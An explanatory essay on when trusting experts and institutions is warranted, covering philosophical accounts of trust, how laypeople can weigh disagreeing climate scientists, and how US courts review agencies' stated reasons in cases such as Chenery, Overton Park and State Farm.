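# When trust in institutions and experts is warranted: judging their reasons or inspecting how they decide

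## What it means to trust an expert or institution with good reason

Most of what people believe about medicine, law, science and public policy comes from experts and institutions whose work they cannot redo. Philosophers ask when this dependence is reasonable. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, traces the question to Plato's *Charmides*, where Socrates wonders whether a person can tell a real doctor from a pretender. Sociologists and political theorists similarly ask what an outsider would have to see before relying on a court, agency or committee.

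A cardiologist advises a patient with an irregular heartbeat to take a blood thinner for the rest of her life. The drug lowers her risk of a stroke but raises her risk of serious bleeding. She is a novice, someone who cannot judge a question in the field from her own knowledge, but she still has to decide. She can check his advice in three ways. She can weigh the reasons he offers, such as that a stroke is more likely than serious bleeding at her age. She can inspect how he reached the advice, including whether he read the heart trace himself, followed a guideline, talked to colleagues, or took money from the drug's manufacturer. Or she can look at his track record, which is how often his past answers proved right when someone could check them.

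Weighing the reasons takes some of the knowledge the patient lacks, and inspecting how the decision was made takes access she mostly won't get. Past results look like the best check for a novice, but she can't get them from her own case. If she takes the drug and has no stroke, she can't tell whether the drug prevented one or she was never going to have one. Only a comparison across many patients would show whether the drug prevents strokes, and someone else has to run it.

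Patients want to hear a doctor's reasons so they can understand the advice as well as check it. According to *Trust and the epistemic goods*, taking a doctor's word can give a patient knowledge, but when the stakes are high people want to understand why things are so. That understanding is a real gain, but it is not a test of the advice, since a fluent but mistaken explanation could leave the patient with the same sense of having understood.

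### Reliance, trust and warrant

Philosophers usually distinguish trust from mere reliance. Annette Baier made this distinction in 1986. In *Trust as an Unquestioning Attitude*, Nguyen illustrates it with a teacher who notices that a colleague passes the door at five to noon every day and starts using this as the signal to leave for class. If the colleague doesn't appear one day, the teacher may be disappointed but has no grounds for complaint. If the colleague had promised to knock, the same failure would be a betrayal.

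Accounts differ on what turns reliance into trust. Viehoff (2023), in *Making Trust Safe for AI?*, sorts the standard answers into four families: optimism about the other person's goodwill or integrity, an expectation that they will respond to being counted on, a readiness to hold them responsible as a fellow participant, and a belief that they have a commitment or obligation and will meet it. The commitment account fits experts and institutions best because, as the philosopher Onora O'Neill observed, a patient may trust a doctor for his professionalism without expecting goodwill from him. An expert or institution is therefore trustworthy in a matter if it is competent and committed enough to be safely relied on in it. A cardiologist is not trustworthy in reading heart traces if she is honest but misreads them, or if she is brilliant but doesn't bother to read them.

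People can have good reason to trust and still not feel trust. After another driver swerved into his car, Nguyen lost his trust in other drivers, although he would have rated their goodwill the same before and after the crash and relied on them just as much. Beginning climbers know that modern ropes do not break in standard circumstances, but they still cannot stop worrying about the rope. It is at least as common for people to feel at ease without good evidence, as when a patient is reassured by a white coat.

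Trust is warranted when the evidence available to the truster supports relying on the expert or institution, whatever she feels. This doesn't guarantee that they are trustworthy, since a careful patient may have good evidence for trusting a doctor who is in fact a fraud. She may also have no evidence that an excellent doctor is trustworthy.

### Reasons that justify and reasons that move

It can be hard to know which reasons to weigh. *Justifiability and AI* (Babic, Cohen and Savulescu, 2026) describes a man named John who suspects that he has caught a disease carried in the blood. A donation van visits his university every month. John knows that the transfusion service tests donated blood and notifies donors who carry the disease, so he donates to get the test. He could ask his doctor for one but cannot be bothered.

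John donated because he wanted to find out and believed that donating would tell him. This is his motivating reason, the consideration that moved him. It explains his decision but doesn't justify it, because a doctor's test would have answered his question equally well without putting blood recipients at risk. A normative reason counts in favour of a decision, whether or not it moved the person deciding, and here the balance of normative reasons favours going to the doctor.

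A good reason can also support an action that someone took for a different reason. Suppose a healthy colleague gives blood to impress someone in the queue. Hospitals need blood, so the donation is easy to defend even if the colleague never thought of that need, whatever one thinks of the donor.

Babic and his co-authors hold that a decision should be judged by the normative reasons for it. Their model is the American appeals judge, who reviews the reasons a trial judge has stated and does not try to find out what moved her. They concede in a footnote that evidence of a bribe to the trial judge would be relevant. This exception deserves more attention, because a judge who sells her verdicts could have written an equally polished opinion for the other side, so the quality of her reasoning does not help predict how she will decide the next case. Someone who can assess a written opinion may have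 good grounds to accept that decision, but to keep relying on the judge, they also need some evidence about what moves her.

### Three meanings of "process"

People who ask to see the process behind a decision may mean the decider's thinking, in this case the cardiologist's. They may mean the group's deliberation, such as what the heart specialists said to one another at their weekly meeting. Or they may mean the formal procedure or method, such as a published rule that adds up points for age, high blood pressure, diabetes and earlier strokes and recommends the drug above a certain total.

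Each can go wrong while the others are sound. Researchers may have tested the scoring rule on thousands of patients, but a tired cardiologist may still enter the wrong age. The specialists may argue openly and well but apply a rule that overstates the risk of stroke, and the minutes of their meeting would record only the good argument. A careful, honest cardiologist may never hear the doubt that a junior colleague kept to herself. Cognition is the hardest of these to check, because asking people why they made a decision does not establish what caused it. Babic and colleagues draw on research into judgment and bias to argue that people may not know the true causes of their own decisions.

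A physics paper shows the same thing on a larger scale. *Epistemic Dependence* (Hardwig, 1985) describes an experiment at the Stanford Linear Accelerator on short-lived "charmed" particles, which led to an article with 99 authors. About 50 physicists worked perhaps 50 person-years to collect the data. The team then split into five geographic groups, measured some 300,000 interesting events in photographs and isolated 47 that involved charmed particles. A few members drafted the article, and the team met to argue over the analysis techniques. Hardwig reports that many of the authors would not know how the team arrived at a given number in it.

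An outsider in that meeting would have heard the deliberation, but she would not have learned from it, or from the method's published rules for accepting or rejecting an event, whether a technician in one of the five groups had mismeasured a photograph. To find that out, someone would have had to measure the photograph again.

### How much of the trust is blind

Hardwig argues that a layperson can rationally believe an expert's claim if she has good reasons to believe that the expert has good reasons for it. This holds even though she has not carried out the inquiry behind the claim, lacks the competence to do so and perhaps could never acquire it, cannot assess the merits of the expert's evidence, and may not even understand it. Otherwise, he thinks, most beliefs in any complex society would be irrational, and would become more so as the society learned more.

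Hardwig concludes that a patient should not make her own diagnosis, even after reading up a little. By asking questions she may catch the more obvious quacks, but to confirm a suspicion that her doctor is incompetent, she would generally have to know what doctors know. She can ask other physicians about him, but then she is relying on them. If she raises an objection, only people with the relevant training can say whether it is any good.

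His one exception is that a layperson may rationally refuse to defer if the expert has a stake in the outcome, is lying, is covering for his peers or is giving in to pressure from them. Such charges matter more to her than to the expert's colleagues, who can test his arguments directly. The exception is wide, because even a patient who cannot judge the pharmacology can find out who paid for the cardiologist's conference trip.

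Hardwig also claims that the layperson's reasons are not evidence for the claim itself, since learning that an expert has evidence for it does not strengthen the case for it. Almassi, in *Experts, Evidence, and Epistemic Independence*, rejects this and thinks that Hardwig's insight about how much experts depend on one another holds without it. Almassi seems to be right. The total evidence in the world stays the same, but the layperson now has more of it, much as someone can get evidence about the temperature from a thermometer without knowing how it works.

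In a second paper, published in 1991, Hardwig called such trust "at least partially blind", and Goldman notes that Hardwig went on to drop the qualifier. The trust is blind in that a person's knowledge may depend on reasons that only other people hold. Kappel (2014) raises a puzzle about this in *Believing on Trust*. If each member of a research team has good grounds to think that the others did their parts properly, then justified belief holds the team together and trust plays no role. Trust plays a role when those grounds are insufficient, and Kappel thinks this is the case Hardwig had in mind. Hardwig doubted that self-interest keeps researchers honest, because colleagues may detect cheating too rarely, and he concluded that science has "no alternative to trust".

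By contrast, Tyler Burge and Richard Foley, as Goldman presents them, hold that a speaker's bare assertion gives the hearer some reason to accept it, even if she knows nothing about the speaker. Burge's Acceptance Principle entitles a person to accept what someone presents as true if she understands it and has no stronger reason not to. Foley distinguishes this "fundamental" authority from "derivative" authority, which depends on the hearer having reasons to think the source is well placed to know. Goldman suspects that both views come from despair, because nobody seems to have enough first-hand evidence to establish that testimony is generally reliable, and without a default reason to accept it people would have to doubt nearly everything they hear.

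A default of believing what people say is enough to start a conversation, but it is little help in deciding whether to take a drug for life. Goldman imagines a driver resting in a parked car with his eyes closed while someone nearby calls out the make and colour of each passing car. The driver may reasonably believe what he hears until he opens his eyes and sees that the speaker is wearing a blindfold. When two experts contradict each other, the default supports believing both, so it can't settle which one is right. Hardwig says a layperson in that position should suspend belief unless she can rank the experts, while Goldman thinks a novice can sometimes find evidence about which of them to believe.

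Kappel's own proposal falls between Hardwig and the defenders of a default. He treats trust as a disposition to believe a source without first working out that it is reliable, and holds that this can yield knowledge if the disposition discriminates between sources and gives way when there are warning signs. On that view, the patient need not have proved anything about her cardiologist, but she does have to be someone who would notice a warning sign such as the blindfold.

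### Trusting a system, and ceasing to question

Much everyday trust is placed in systems rather than people. The German sociologist Niklas Luhmann drew this distinction in a short 1968 book, published in English as part of *Trust and Power* (1979), in which he treated trust as a way of coping with more possibilities than anyone can work through. Someone who accepts banknotes assumes that the monetary system works, without having judged the character of a central banker. Since she cannot inspect the system, she also assumes that its internal controls work.

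People have trusted paracetamol to relieve pain for decades, Babic and colleagues point out, though researchers still do not fully understand how it works. Trust in such a drug rests on clinical testing and the credibility of the body that certifies it. If people believed that the FDA, the American drug regulator, had no interest in protecting patients, its approval would not lead them to trust a drug. Babic and colleagues acknowledge that institutions can abuse this trust and that people may overrate an institution's credibility. A novice who trusts a system relies on people inside it to do the checking, and so needs evidence that those people find errors. The fact that a regulator has never withdrawn a drug is not enough, because it may be very good at its job or may not be looking for problems.

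Nguyen's account of trust raises a difficulty for the idea of checking. He argues that to trust something is to rely on it while putting its reliability out of mind. Someone who trusts a thing is disposed to accept at once that it will do its job, and to turn aside questions about that acceptance. An experienced climber doesn't think about her rope, which frees her to think about the climb. Nguyen thinks people need to trust some things in this way because their minds are limited. But on this account, a patient who looks up every prescription before taking it relies on her doctor without trusting him.

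The conflict is limited, because Nguyen allows people to question a source before they trust it and to keep asking general questions afterwards. For example, a scientist who studies the failings of human memory still trusts her own memory if she acts on what she remembers about breakfast. He thinks only strong contrary evidence should make people reconsider their trust. Some philosophers would not accept even this limit on questioning. Viehoff cites cases from the philosopher Gordon in which a person seems to trust someone while monitoring whether they comply.

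Whether trust is warranted depends on the evidence a person has, not on how often she thinks about it. A patient can stop questioning a clinic and still be warranted in trusting it if she looked into it beforehand, or if she has good evidence that inspectors do. The danger is that she will keep setting questions aside after the evidence no longer supports her trust, as a climber might keep trusting a rope that has aged.

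The value of a check depends on what someone examines, who examines it, and which errors the examination would reveal or miss. Suppose the patient takes her cardiologist's letter to a second cardiologist, who examines the stated reasons and has the knowledge to do so. He would probably notice if the letter ignored a kidney problem, but probably not if a manufacturer's fee had tipped the choice between two equally defensible drugs, because the letter would read the same either way. If both doctors had learned the same mistaken guideline, he would confirm the mistake and make her more confident in it.

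## Laypeople weighing the arguments of climate scientists

The patient's second cardiologist could follow the reasoning in the letter and test it against what he knew. Most citizens can't do this when scientists disagree about global warming. Suppose one scientist explains on the evening news that greenhouse gases from human activity have caused most of the recent warming. Another replies that climate models exaggerate the effect of carbon dioxide and that natural variation accounts for most of the change. A citizen watching cannot run a climate model or judge how it handles clouds, but she may soon have to vote on a carbon tax.

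Goldman calls this the problem of the novice and two experts. A climate scientist can judge a colleague by comparing the colleague's answers with her own, but the citizen has no answers of her own, or none she trusts enough to use. She also can't assume that both speakers are experts. In Goldman's strong sense, an expert has many true beliefs about a field, far more than most people have, and the skill to find true answers to new questions in it. Someone can know all the published evidence, and what every prominent researcher thinks of it, and still be wrong about the main questions. He would be an expert only in a weaker sense, but on television he could sound as well informed as an expert in the strong sense.

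Goldman lists five kinds of evidence that might help her choose. She can consider the two scientists' arguments, how many other experts agree with each of them, and how people able to judge expertise rate the two, including the universities that gave them their degrees. She can also check their track records and look for interests or biases that might distort their views.

### What a novice can learn from an argument

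Much of any technical argument consists of what Goldman calls esoteric statements, which belong to the field and can't be checked from a layperson's own knowledge. An example is a statement about how much a doubling of carbon dioxide would warm the planet. She may be able to check exoteric statements, which lie outside the field, such as a claim that a speaker's institute takes money from an oil company. Even if she accepts the esoteric statements, she will struggle to judge how strongly they support the conclusion.

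A hearer has direct justification for a conclusion if she is justified in believing the premises and in thinking that they strongly support it. The citizen will rarely have this, but she might get indirect justification from the way the debate goes. Suppose the first scientist answers every piece of evidence that the second one offers, while he never answers hers. The citizen can't tell whether the answers are right, but Goldman thinks she may still take the pattern as an inconclusive sign that the first scientist knows more, and infer that the scientist's conclusion is more likely to be true.

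This sign is easy to fake. Goldman warns that skilled debaters and well-coached witnesses can seem better informed than they are. Levy (2024), in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, expects well-prepared debaters to outshine experts every time, unless the experts are also good at debating. The citizen does better to ignore how smoothly a scientist speaks and notice whether he answers an objection at all, though she has to understand enough to tell whether he has answered it or changed the subject.

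Weisberg and colleagues (2008), in *The Seductive Allure of Neuroscience Explanations*, tested how well people discount irrelevant technical material. They gave people good and bad short explanations of psychological findings, such as the finding that people who know a fact overestimate how many others know it. The good explanation was that people have trouble setting their own knowledge aside when they imagine someone else's point of view. The bad one merely restated the finding, saying that people make more mistakes when they judge what others know. Another version of each explanation added a remark about brain scans and the frontal lobes that explained nothing further. 81 adults without training, 22 students on a neuroscience course and 48 experts rated how satisfying the explanations were, from −3 to +3.

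All three groups preferred the good explanations, but the irrelevant neuroscience raised the untrained adults' average rating of the bad ones from about −0.7 to just above zero. It also raised the students' ratings of the bad explanations, even after a term of the course. It did not raise the experts' ratings of them, and the experts rated a good explanation lower when it contained the irrelevant remark.

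Later studies suggest that the effect is real but modest. *Neuroscience explanations really do satisfy* (Bennett and McLaughlin, 2024) combined 60 experiments and found a mild effect that varied a good deal between studies. Pictures of brains seem to matter less than words about them. *On the (non)persuasive power of a brain image* (Michael and colleagues, 2013) pooled ten experiments with nearly 2,000 participants and found that adding a brain image to an article made it little or no more convincing.

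Mathematics can impress people in the same way. Eriksson (2012), in *The nonsense math effect*, asked 200 people with postgraduate degrees to rate the quality of the research in two real abstracts. He randomly chose one of the abstracts and added a sentence with an equation from an unrelated paper, which made no sense in that context. About 62 per cent of the participants with degrees in the humanities or social sciences rated the abstract with the equation higher, compared with about 46 per cent of those with degrees in mathematics, science or technology. The size of the effect is uncertain because this was one experiment with one meaningless sentence, but the result suggests that a long education in one field does little to stop people being impressed by nonsense in another.

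In Weisberg's study, untrained adults could recognise an empty explanation in ordinary words, but did worse when it included irrelevant technical material about brain scans. Nobody told them that the material was irrelevant. A citizen watching a debate may hear the other side point out such a flaw, but the objection may be as technical as the claim.

### Counting the experts

The citizen could set the arguments aside and count the scientists on each side. Goldman uses Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence, to work out when this makes sense. The strength of an expert's word is its likelihood ratio, the probability that she would assert a claim if it were true divided by the probability that she would assert it if it were false.

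Suppose a citizen starts with even odds that human activity has caused most of the warming. A scientist tells her that it has. The probability that the scientist would say so is 80 per cent if the claim is true and 20 per cent if it is false. The likelihood ratio is therefore 4, so her odds rise to 4 to 1, a probability of 80 per cent.

When a second scientist agrees, the citizen multiplies the odds by another ratio. This is the probability that the second scientist would agree if the first were right, divided by the probability that he would agree if she were wrong. If he has worked independently and is just as reliable, this ratio is also 4, so the odds become 16 to 1 and the probability rises to 94 per cent. But if he repeats whatever she says, he would agree in either case, so the ratio is 1 and the probability stays at 80 per cent. Goldman points out that even someone who echoes her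 on only 40 per cent of occasions adds nothing, if he is just as likely to do it when she is wrong as when she is right.

Many scientists fall between these extremes. The second scientist may read the first one's analysis and look for problems she had not considered. His agreement is then evidence for her conclusion, because he might have caught a mistake. If he would endorse her conclusion 90 per cent of the time when it was right and 45 per cent when it was wrong, the ratio is 2, and his endorsement raises the probability that she is right to 89 per cent.

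A smaller group can therefore outweigh a larger one. Suppose two scientists who worked independently affirm that humans have caused the warming and five equally reliable ones deny it, but four of the five only repeat the fifth. The five together divide the odds by 4 only once, from 16 to 1 to 4 to 1, so the citizen should still believe the two. Goldman says he would not tell a novice to side with creationists even if they outnumbered evolutionary scientists. He assumes creationists depend more on their leaders' opinions.

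Experts who agree may also provide no more evidence than a single expert, even if none of them copied another. In *Belief Dependence*, Barnett imagines a woman who tells the sex of chickens by their head movements, while millions of other people do it by their strut. Each method is right 90 per cent of the time, and nobody ever misapplies either. If she says that a chicken is female and the millions say it is male, an onlooker should consider both answers equally likely, because the millions were bound to agree with one another. According to Barnett, when an outsider could have predicted with certainty that a group of experts would agree, their shared belief is no stronger as evidence than the belief of one member alone.

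Climate scientists who relied on the same model could likewise all make the same mistake. But their agreement would still count for something, since they could have disagreed about how far to trust the model. Alves and Posselt, in *Desacordo e deferência a especialistas*, give a similar case in their account of the philosopher Jennifer Lackey. Two specialists separately read the same new book and accept its claim. A novice who hears from both has more reason to believe the claim than if she had heard from only one, because each brought their own training to the book.

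### Followers who choose well

Coady (2007), in *When experts disagree*, rejects the principle that a wholly dependent opinion adds nothing. In the example that Alves and Posselt take from him, sensible people repeat whatever a certain weather forecaster says. They may be bad forecasters themselves but good judges of forecasters, because they know how often he has been right. If so, their reliance on him is evidence that he is worth relying on. Coady objects that Goldman's argument overlooks this by assuming that a follower's agreement cannot change the probability that the expert is right.

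Suppose the citizen thinks the first scientist is equally likely to be right 80 per cent of the time or to be only guessing. Hearing the scientist's claim then raises its probability from 50 to only 65 per cent. The citizen later learns that a follower has repeated the claim. This follower can tell good climate scientists from bad ones and repeats only what the good ones say. She can therefore conclude that the scientist is good, and the probability rises to 80 per cent, although the follower has done no climate science.

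Goldman could accept this result because the follower meets Goldman's own condition for adding evidence. The follower is more likely to repeat the scientist when she is right (62 per cent) than when she is wrong (29 per cent), because good scientists are right more often. Barnett is also sympathetic to the view that a person who checks a source before copying it is already partly independent of it. Followers can add evidence only if the citizen doesn't already know how reliable the source is and they chose it with care, rather than following just anyone.

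Many of the scientists who endorse the mainstream view of climate change do not study the climate. A chemist in a national academy may never have built a climate model, but she may be good at telling a well-run research field from a badly run one. If so, her support is some evidence that climatologists know what they are doing, though a layperson needs a reason to think she is a good judge.

### Interests and track records

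An expert's financial interests are among the easier things for a novice to find out. Goldman cites a 1999 study of published research on new cancer drugs, in which 38 per cent of the studies funded by non-profit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5 per cent of those funded by drug companies. Companies may have chosen to fund research on the more promising drugs, so the gap does not prove that money distorted the results. But a reader still learns little from a favourable study that a company paid for, since company-funded studies were rarely unfavourable. A bias that affects a whole field is much harder for a novice to detect, because the experts she might ask would share it.

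Goldman thinks track records may be the novice's best evidence. She can check an expert's past answers even if she could not have worked them out herself, because a question can be esoteric (answerable only by experts) at one time and exoteric (answerable by anyone) at another. In 2000, ordinary people could not work out whether there would be an eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone there on that day will be able to see whether there is one. Someone who keeps getting such questions right probably has knowledge that the novice lacks. If she can confirm this for a few experts, she also has some reason to trust the people they have trained or recommended.

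A climate forecast becomes easier to check as the years pass. The citizen can compare a warming forecast from 1990 with the temperatures since then, if she accepts the temperature record. But one long forecast is a small sample, and a forecaster may be right by luck or for the wrong reasons. Researchers can't test climate scientists on hundreds of planets with known answers, the way they have tested fingerprint examiners on hundreds of prints.

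### Anderson's criteria and the climate

The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson is more hopeful about what citizens can do. In *Democracy, Public Policy, and Lay Assessments of Scientific Testimony* (2011), she asks whether a policy can be democratically legitimate if it depends on science that ordinary citizens cannot assess. She thinks it can, provided they can reliably judge what trustworthy experts agree on. She claims that making this judgment about global warming is easy for anyone with an ordinary education and access to the Web.

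Her first criterion is expertise. As Levy reports it, people with doctorates rank above those with master's degrees, active researchers rank above people who only have a doctorate, and researchers who have won major grants and awards rank higher still. Her second criterion is honesty, and she counts it against a scientist if he has a conflict of interest, has faked data or quotes opponents out of context. Her third is epistemic responsibility, or being answerable to other researchers. A scientist fails it if he hides his data, avoids peer review, or keeps repeating a claim without responding to people who have refuted it. The citizen should then find out whether the experts who pass these tests agree.

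She could begin by looking up the two scientists on the news. A search would probably tell her whether each has a doctorate in a relevant subject, still publishes climate research, and takes money from a company with a stake in the answer. It might also turn up published criticism of their work and any replies. If the second scientist turned out to be a retired engineer who had never answered his critics, she would have good reason to prefer the first, even without understanding either argument.

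A layperson could also look for evidence of a consensus. Oreskes (2004), in *The Scientific Consensus on Climate Change*, examined 928 abstracts of papers on climate change and found none that rejected the view that humans were causing warming. Doran and Zimmerman (2009), in *Examining the Scientific Consensus on Climate Change*, asked more than 3,000 earth scientists whether human activity was a significant factor in changing global temperatures. About 82 per cent said yes, as did 75 of the 77 climate specialists who published mainly on the subject. That group is small, but Anderegg and colleagues (2010), in *Expert Credibility in Climate Change*, used a list of 1,372 climate researchers and found that 97 to 98 per cent of the most active ones accepted the mainstream view.

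A minority report from a US Senate committee, published in 2008 and 2009, listed more than 700 scientists who disputed that humans were causing global warming. On Anderson's ranking, the citizen should not give this total much weight until she knows how many of those listed do climate research.

Anderson acknowledges that American public opinion lagged behind the scientific consensus, and looks for the causes in the country's political culture. A citizen can learn from the surveys that nearly all the specialists agree, but can't learn the answer to Goldman's question, which is whether they would have agreed even if they were wrong.

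### Why criticism makes agreement count

The philosopher Helen Longino and the historian of science Naomi Oreskes argue that whether trust in scientists is warranted depends on how scientists treat one another's work. In *Science as Social Knowledge* (1990) and *The Fate of Knowledge* (2002), Longino argues that objectivity belongs to a community rather than to its individual members. To be objective, a community needs recognised places for criticism, such as journals and conferences, and shared standards for judging it. Its members must change their views in response to good criticism. They must also treat one another as intellectual equals, so that a view does not win because powerful people hold it.

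In *Why Trust Science?*, Oreskes (2019) similarly argues that scientific claims deserve trust because a community of experts has examined and challenged them. One of her examples is the American doctor Edward Clarke, who claimed in the 1870s that higher education damaged women's fertility by drawing energy away from their reproductive organs. Another doctor, Mary Putnam Jacobi, objected that he had studied very few women, and collected evidence from many more. Oreskes takes such examples to show that a community of similar people can miss errors that a more diverse one would notice.

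This account explains how scientists who depend on one another can still provide separate evidence. In Goldman's calculation, a second scientist's agreement adds evidence if he is more likely to agree with the first when she is right than when she is wrong. He probably meets this condition if he has looked for mistakes in her work and would have gained by finding one, even if he uses her data. If he would have lost his job for objecting, his agreement may add no evidence.

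The citizen therefore needs to know whether dissenters can publish, whether others answer them, and whether anyone has changed their mind as a result. She no longer needs to judge the argument about clouds. These questions concern the group's deliberation and its formal procedures, such as peer review. She can find some of the answers in journals, but she sees little of any private pressure on dissenters, which is partly why the climate scientists' emails leaked in 2009 attracted so much attention. Even if criticism works well, the scientists may be wrong, because the evidence that would correct them may not exist yet.

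### Whether using the criteria takes expertise

Levy agrees these are good signs of reliable expertise, but argues that a novice cannot use them to settle a dispute that persists. Climate sceptics rarely deny that they are in the minority, but they claim that the majority is guilty of groupthink. To assess this charge, a novice would have to know how much climate scientists should defer to one another. Scientists in every field rely on results they cannot check, and Levy thinks the right amount of deference varies by field, so only someone who knows the field well could tell whether there is too much.

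Levy finds the same difficulty with the other criteria. Sceptics have taken money from industry, but many climate scientists also depend on grants for their salaries and care about prestige. People often reply that a scientist who overturned the consensus would become famous. Levy answers that overturning it would probably take years of work and the cooperation of many laboratories, and that a dissenter might never get the support to begin. He doesn't believe that climate scientists are as biased as the industry's allies, but he argues that a citizen can't establish this for herself.

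The citizen can't settle the matter by checking credentials, either. Frederick Seitz, a former president of the US National Academy of Sciences, allied himself with people spreading doubt about the science. Another critic, William Happer, is a physicist. She might dismiss him as an outsider, but climate science draws heavily on physics, so she would need to know whether his kind of physics is relevant. Philosophers call it "epistemic trespassing" when experts judge questions outside their own field. Levy argues that if experts are unreliable when they do this, novices who judge experts are likely to be at least as unreliable.

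He concludes that people mostly use the criteria to extend trust they already have. Someone who trusts the well-known universities and journals will trust the scientists they endorse, and someone who trusts other institutions will trust other scientists, though both may check credentials equally carefully. An experiment by Kahan, Jenkins-Smith and Braman (2011), in *Cultural Cognition of Scientific Consensus*, gives this some support. They showed about 1,500 American adults a fictional scientist with a doctorate, a post at a leading university and membership of the National Academy of Sciences. Some participants read that he thought climate change was a serious danger, and others that he thought the evidence was too weak to say so. Participants were much more likely to call him a trustworthy expert if his view suited their political and social values, even though his credentials were the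 same in both versions.

Levy's argument is most convincing about someone who believes that the journals and academies are corrupt. Anderson's criteria will not help that person much, because the evidence Anderson would have people look up comes from these institutions. But the criteria may still help a citizen who is merely uninformed. Goldman asks only whether a novice can have good reason to give one expert somewhat more credence than another, which doesn't require settling the dispute. A novice who learns that only one of the two scientists does climate research has reason to give that scientist more credence, even if she can't say exactly how much more.

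Levy also argues that if track records could settle a dispute, people would already have used them and the dispute would be over. This does not follow, because some people may have looked at the record, changed their minds and stopped arguing while others carried on. A continuing dispute shows that the record has not persuaded everyone, but it may still have helped those who stopped arguing.

Giubilini, Gur-Arie and Jamrozik (2025) give the public's judgment an even larger role, holding that a person's authority as an expert depends partly on whether the public considers them reliable. Watson (2025), in *Expert Authority and Objectivity*, replies that the public is not equipped to decide between experts who disagree. Kahan's results are a problem for the first view, because on that view the fictional scientist would have gained or lost authority with the same people depending on whether they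 liked his conclusion.

Levy would rather change the environment in which people choose whom to believe than teach them better criteria. He compares the problem to trade in growing cities, where buyers could no longer rely on knowing the seller. Governments regulated some goods, and merchants formed trade associations and stock exchanges that gave strangers a reason to deal with one another. Levy wants something similar for information, so that reliable news sources reach more people and genuine experts are easier to find than charlatans. He admits this would be hard without giving too much power to governments or companies. Citizens would also have to trust whoever decided which sources were reliable.

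## Government agencies judged by their written reasons

A federal judge who reviews an American agency's decision may know little more about the science than a citizen watching two scientists argue on television. Unlike the citizen, she can make officials answer her, because she can throw out a decision they explain badly. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026) describes the problem that such review must address. The Interstate Commerce Commission, which Congress created in 1887 to regulate railways, needed professional economists, telegraph networks and statistical analysis for its work. Elected politicians could not easily understand this work, so they could not make sure that it served the public.

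Under the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, judges must set aside an agency's decision if it is "arbitrary, capricious, an abuse of discretion", or otherwise unlawful. They read the agency's reasons and the record of the information its officials had, and assess whether the reasons are sound, without redoing the agency's work.

### Only the reasons the agency gave

In the late 1930s, the managers of a utility company bought its shares while the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the stock market regulator, was considering plans to reorganise the company. The SEC would not let them exchange these shares on the same terms as other shareholders. It based its refusal on what it took to be settled judge-made rules about people in positions of trust. In *Securities Comm'n v. Chenery Corp* (1943), the U.S. Supreme Court found that those rules did not justify the refusal.

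The SEC might also have defended its order by drawing on its own experience of how managers behave during reorganisations. The Supreme Court thought this irrelevant, because the SEC had made no findings based on that experience. The Court said it required only that the grounds on which an agency acted can support its decision, not that the agency justify it with "artistic refinement".

The case went back to the SEC, which reconsidered it, revised its reasoning and reached the same result. In 1947 the Supreme Court upheld the order. Justice Robert Jackson protested that his colleagues were approving the same order they had struck down four years earlier. The managers had gained only a delay, but SEC officials had now committed themselves to a view about managers who trade during a reorganisation, and other companies could hold them to it.

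Judges hold agencies to their stated reasons more strictly than they hold Congress or trial judges. Stack (2007) points out in *The Constitutional Foundations of Chenery* that the Supreme Court regularly upholds federal laws on grounds that Congress never stated, and that an appeals court may affirm a trial judge who gave the wrong reasons. One argument for the difference is that Congress gave the policy choice to the agency, and a judge who supplied a missing reason would be making that choice herself. A second, practical argument is that a good lawyer can find a respectable reason for almost any decision after it has been made, so a post hoc explanation is weak evidence that officials thought the matter through.

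The Court applied the rule in 2020 to the Trump administration's attempt to end a programme protecting people from deportation if they had been brought to the United States as children. Nine months after the original decision, a new secretary of homeland security wrote a fuller defence of it. The majority disregarded most of what she had added, because she had chosen to explain the old decision rather than make a new one.

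### Officials' minds and the exception for bad faith

In *United States v. Morgan* (1941), the Supreme Court said that lawyers should never have questioned the secretary of agriculture about how he had set maximum fees for livestock brokers at the Kansas City stockyards. The brokers' lawyers had asked him how much of the record he had studied and whom he had consulted. A judge who doubted that an agency had given its real reasons might want to ask the same questions. But nobody may cross-examine a judge about how she reached her verdict, and the justices thought administrators deserved the same respect.

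Thirty years later, in *Citizens to Preserve Overton Park v. Volpe* (1971), the Court allowed exceptions. Congress had forbidden the secretary of transportation to fund a road through a public park if there was a "feasible and prudent" alternative. The secretary, John Volpe, approved a six-lane motorway through a park in Memphis without explaining why he had rejected the alternatives. When residents sued, the government offered affidavits that officials had written for the lawsuit. The justices dismissed these as after-the-fact rationalisations and told the lower court to review the full record that was before Volpe when he made his decision. If the record did not explain the decision, the lower court could question the officials.

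The justices added that where an agency has made formal findings, a challenger must make "a strong showing of bad faith or improper behavior" before questioning anyone. That showing is hard to make because the best evidence of bad faith is usually in the files and memories the challenger is asking to examine.

### What counts as an adequate reason

In 1981 the federal road-safety agency cancelled a rule that would have made carmakers fit either airbags or automatic seat belts. Most carmakers planned to fit belts that people could detach. Officials reasoned that many people would detach them, so the rule might save few lives. In *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983), all nine justices found this reasoning inadequate because the agency could have required airbags instead and had not explained why it didn't.

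The Court held that a decision is arbitrary if the agency relied on factors that Congress did not intend it to consider, or entirely ignored an important aspect of the problem. It is also arbitrary if the agency's explanation contradicts the evidence before it, or is too implausible to be explained by a difference of view or by expertise. An intelligent outsider can often find such faults. A judge with no engineering training can notice that officials never discussed an airbag rule, though she would struggle to estimate how many drivers would detach their belts.

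But judges do not look for these faults impartially. Miles and Sunstein (2008), in *The Real World of Arbitrariness Review*, studied appeals court rulings on environmental and labour agencies and found that judges appointed by Democratic presidents were far more likely to find a decision arbitrary if it was conservative than if it was liberal. The reverse was true of Republican appointees. Review can still change what agencies do. Schuck and Elliott (1990), in *To the Chevron Station*, followed cases that judges had sent back to agencies and found that the challengers won major changes in about 40 per cent of them. In the rest, the agency presumably acted more like the SEC.

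The Supreme Court has recently told judges to be less demanding. *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* (2025) concerned a federal board's approval of an 88-mile railway to carry crude oil out of a Utah basin. The board had written an environmental report of more than 3,600 pages, but an appeals court faulted the report for saying too little about the extra drilling and refining the railway might cause elsewhere. The justices reversed, holding that judges should defer substantially to an agency's choices about the scope and detail of such reports.

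In another 2025 case, *FDA v. Wages and White Lion Investments*, the FDA had told makers of flavoured e-cigarettes that their marketing plans would be critical to their applications, but then didn't consider the plans. The justices sent the case back for a lower court to decide whether this was harmless. They noted that an agency need not reconsider a decision if its mistake clearly didn't affect the result, which limits the *Chenery* rule.

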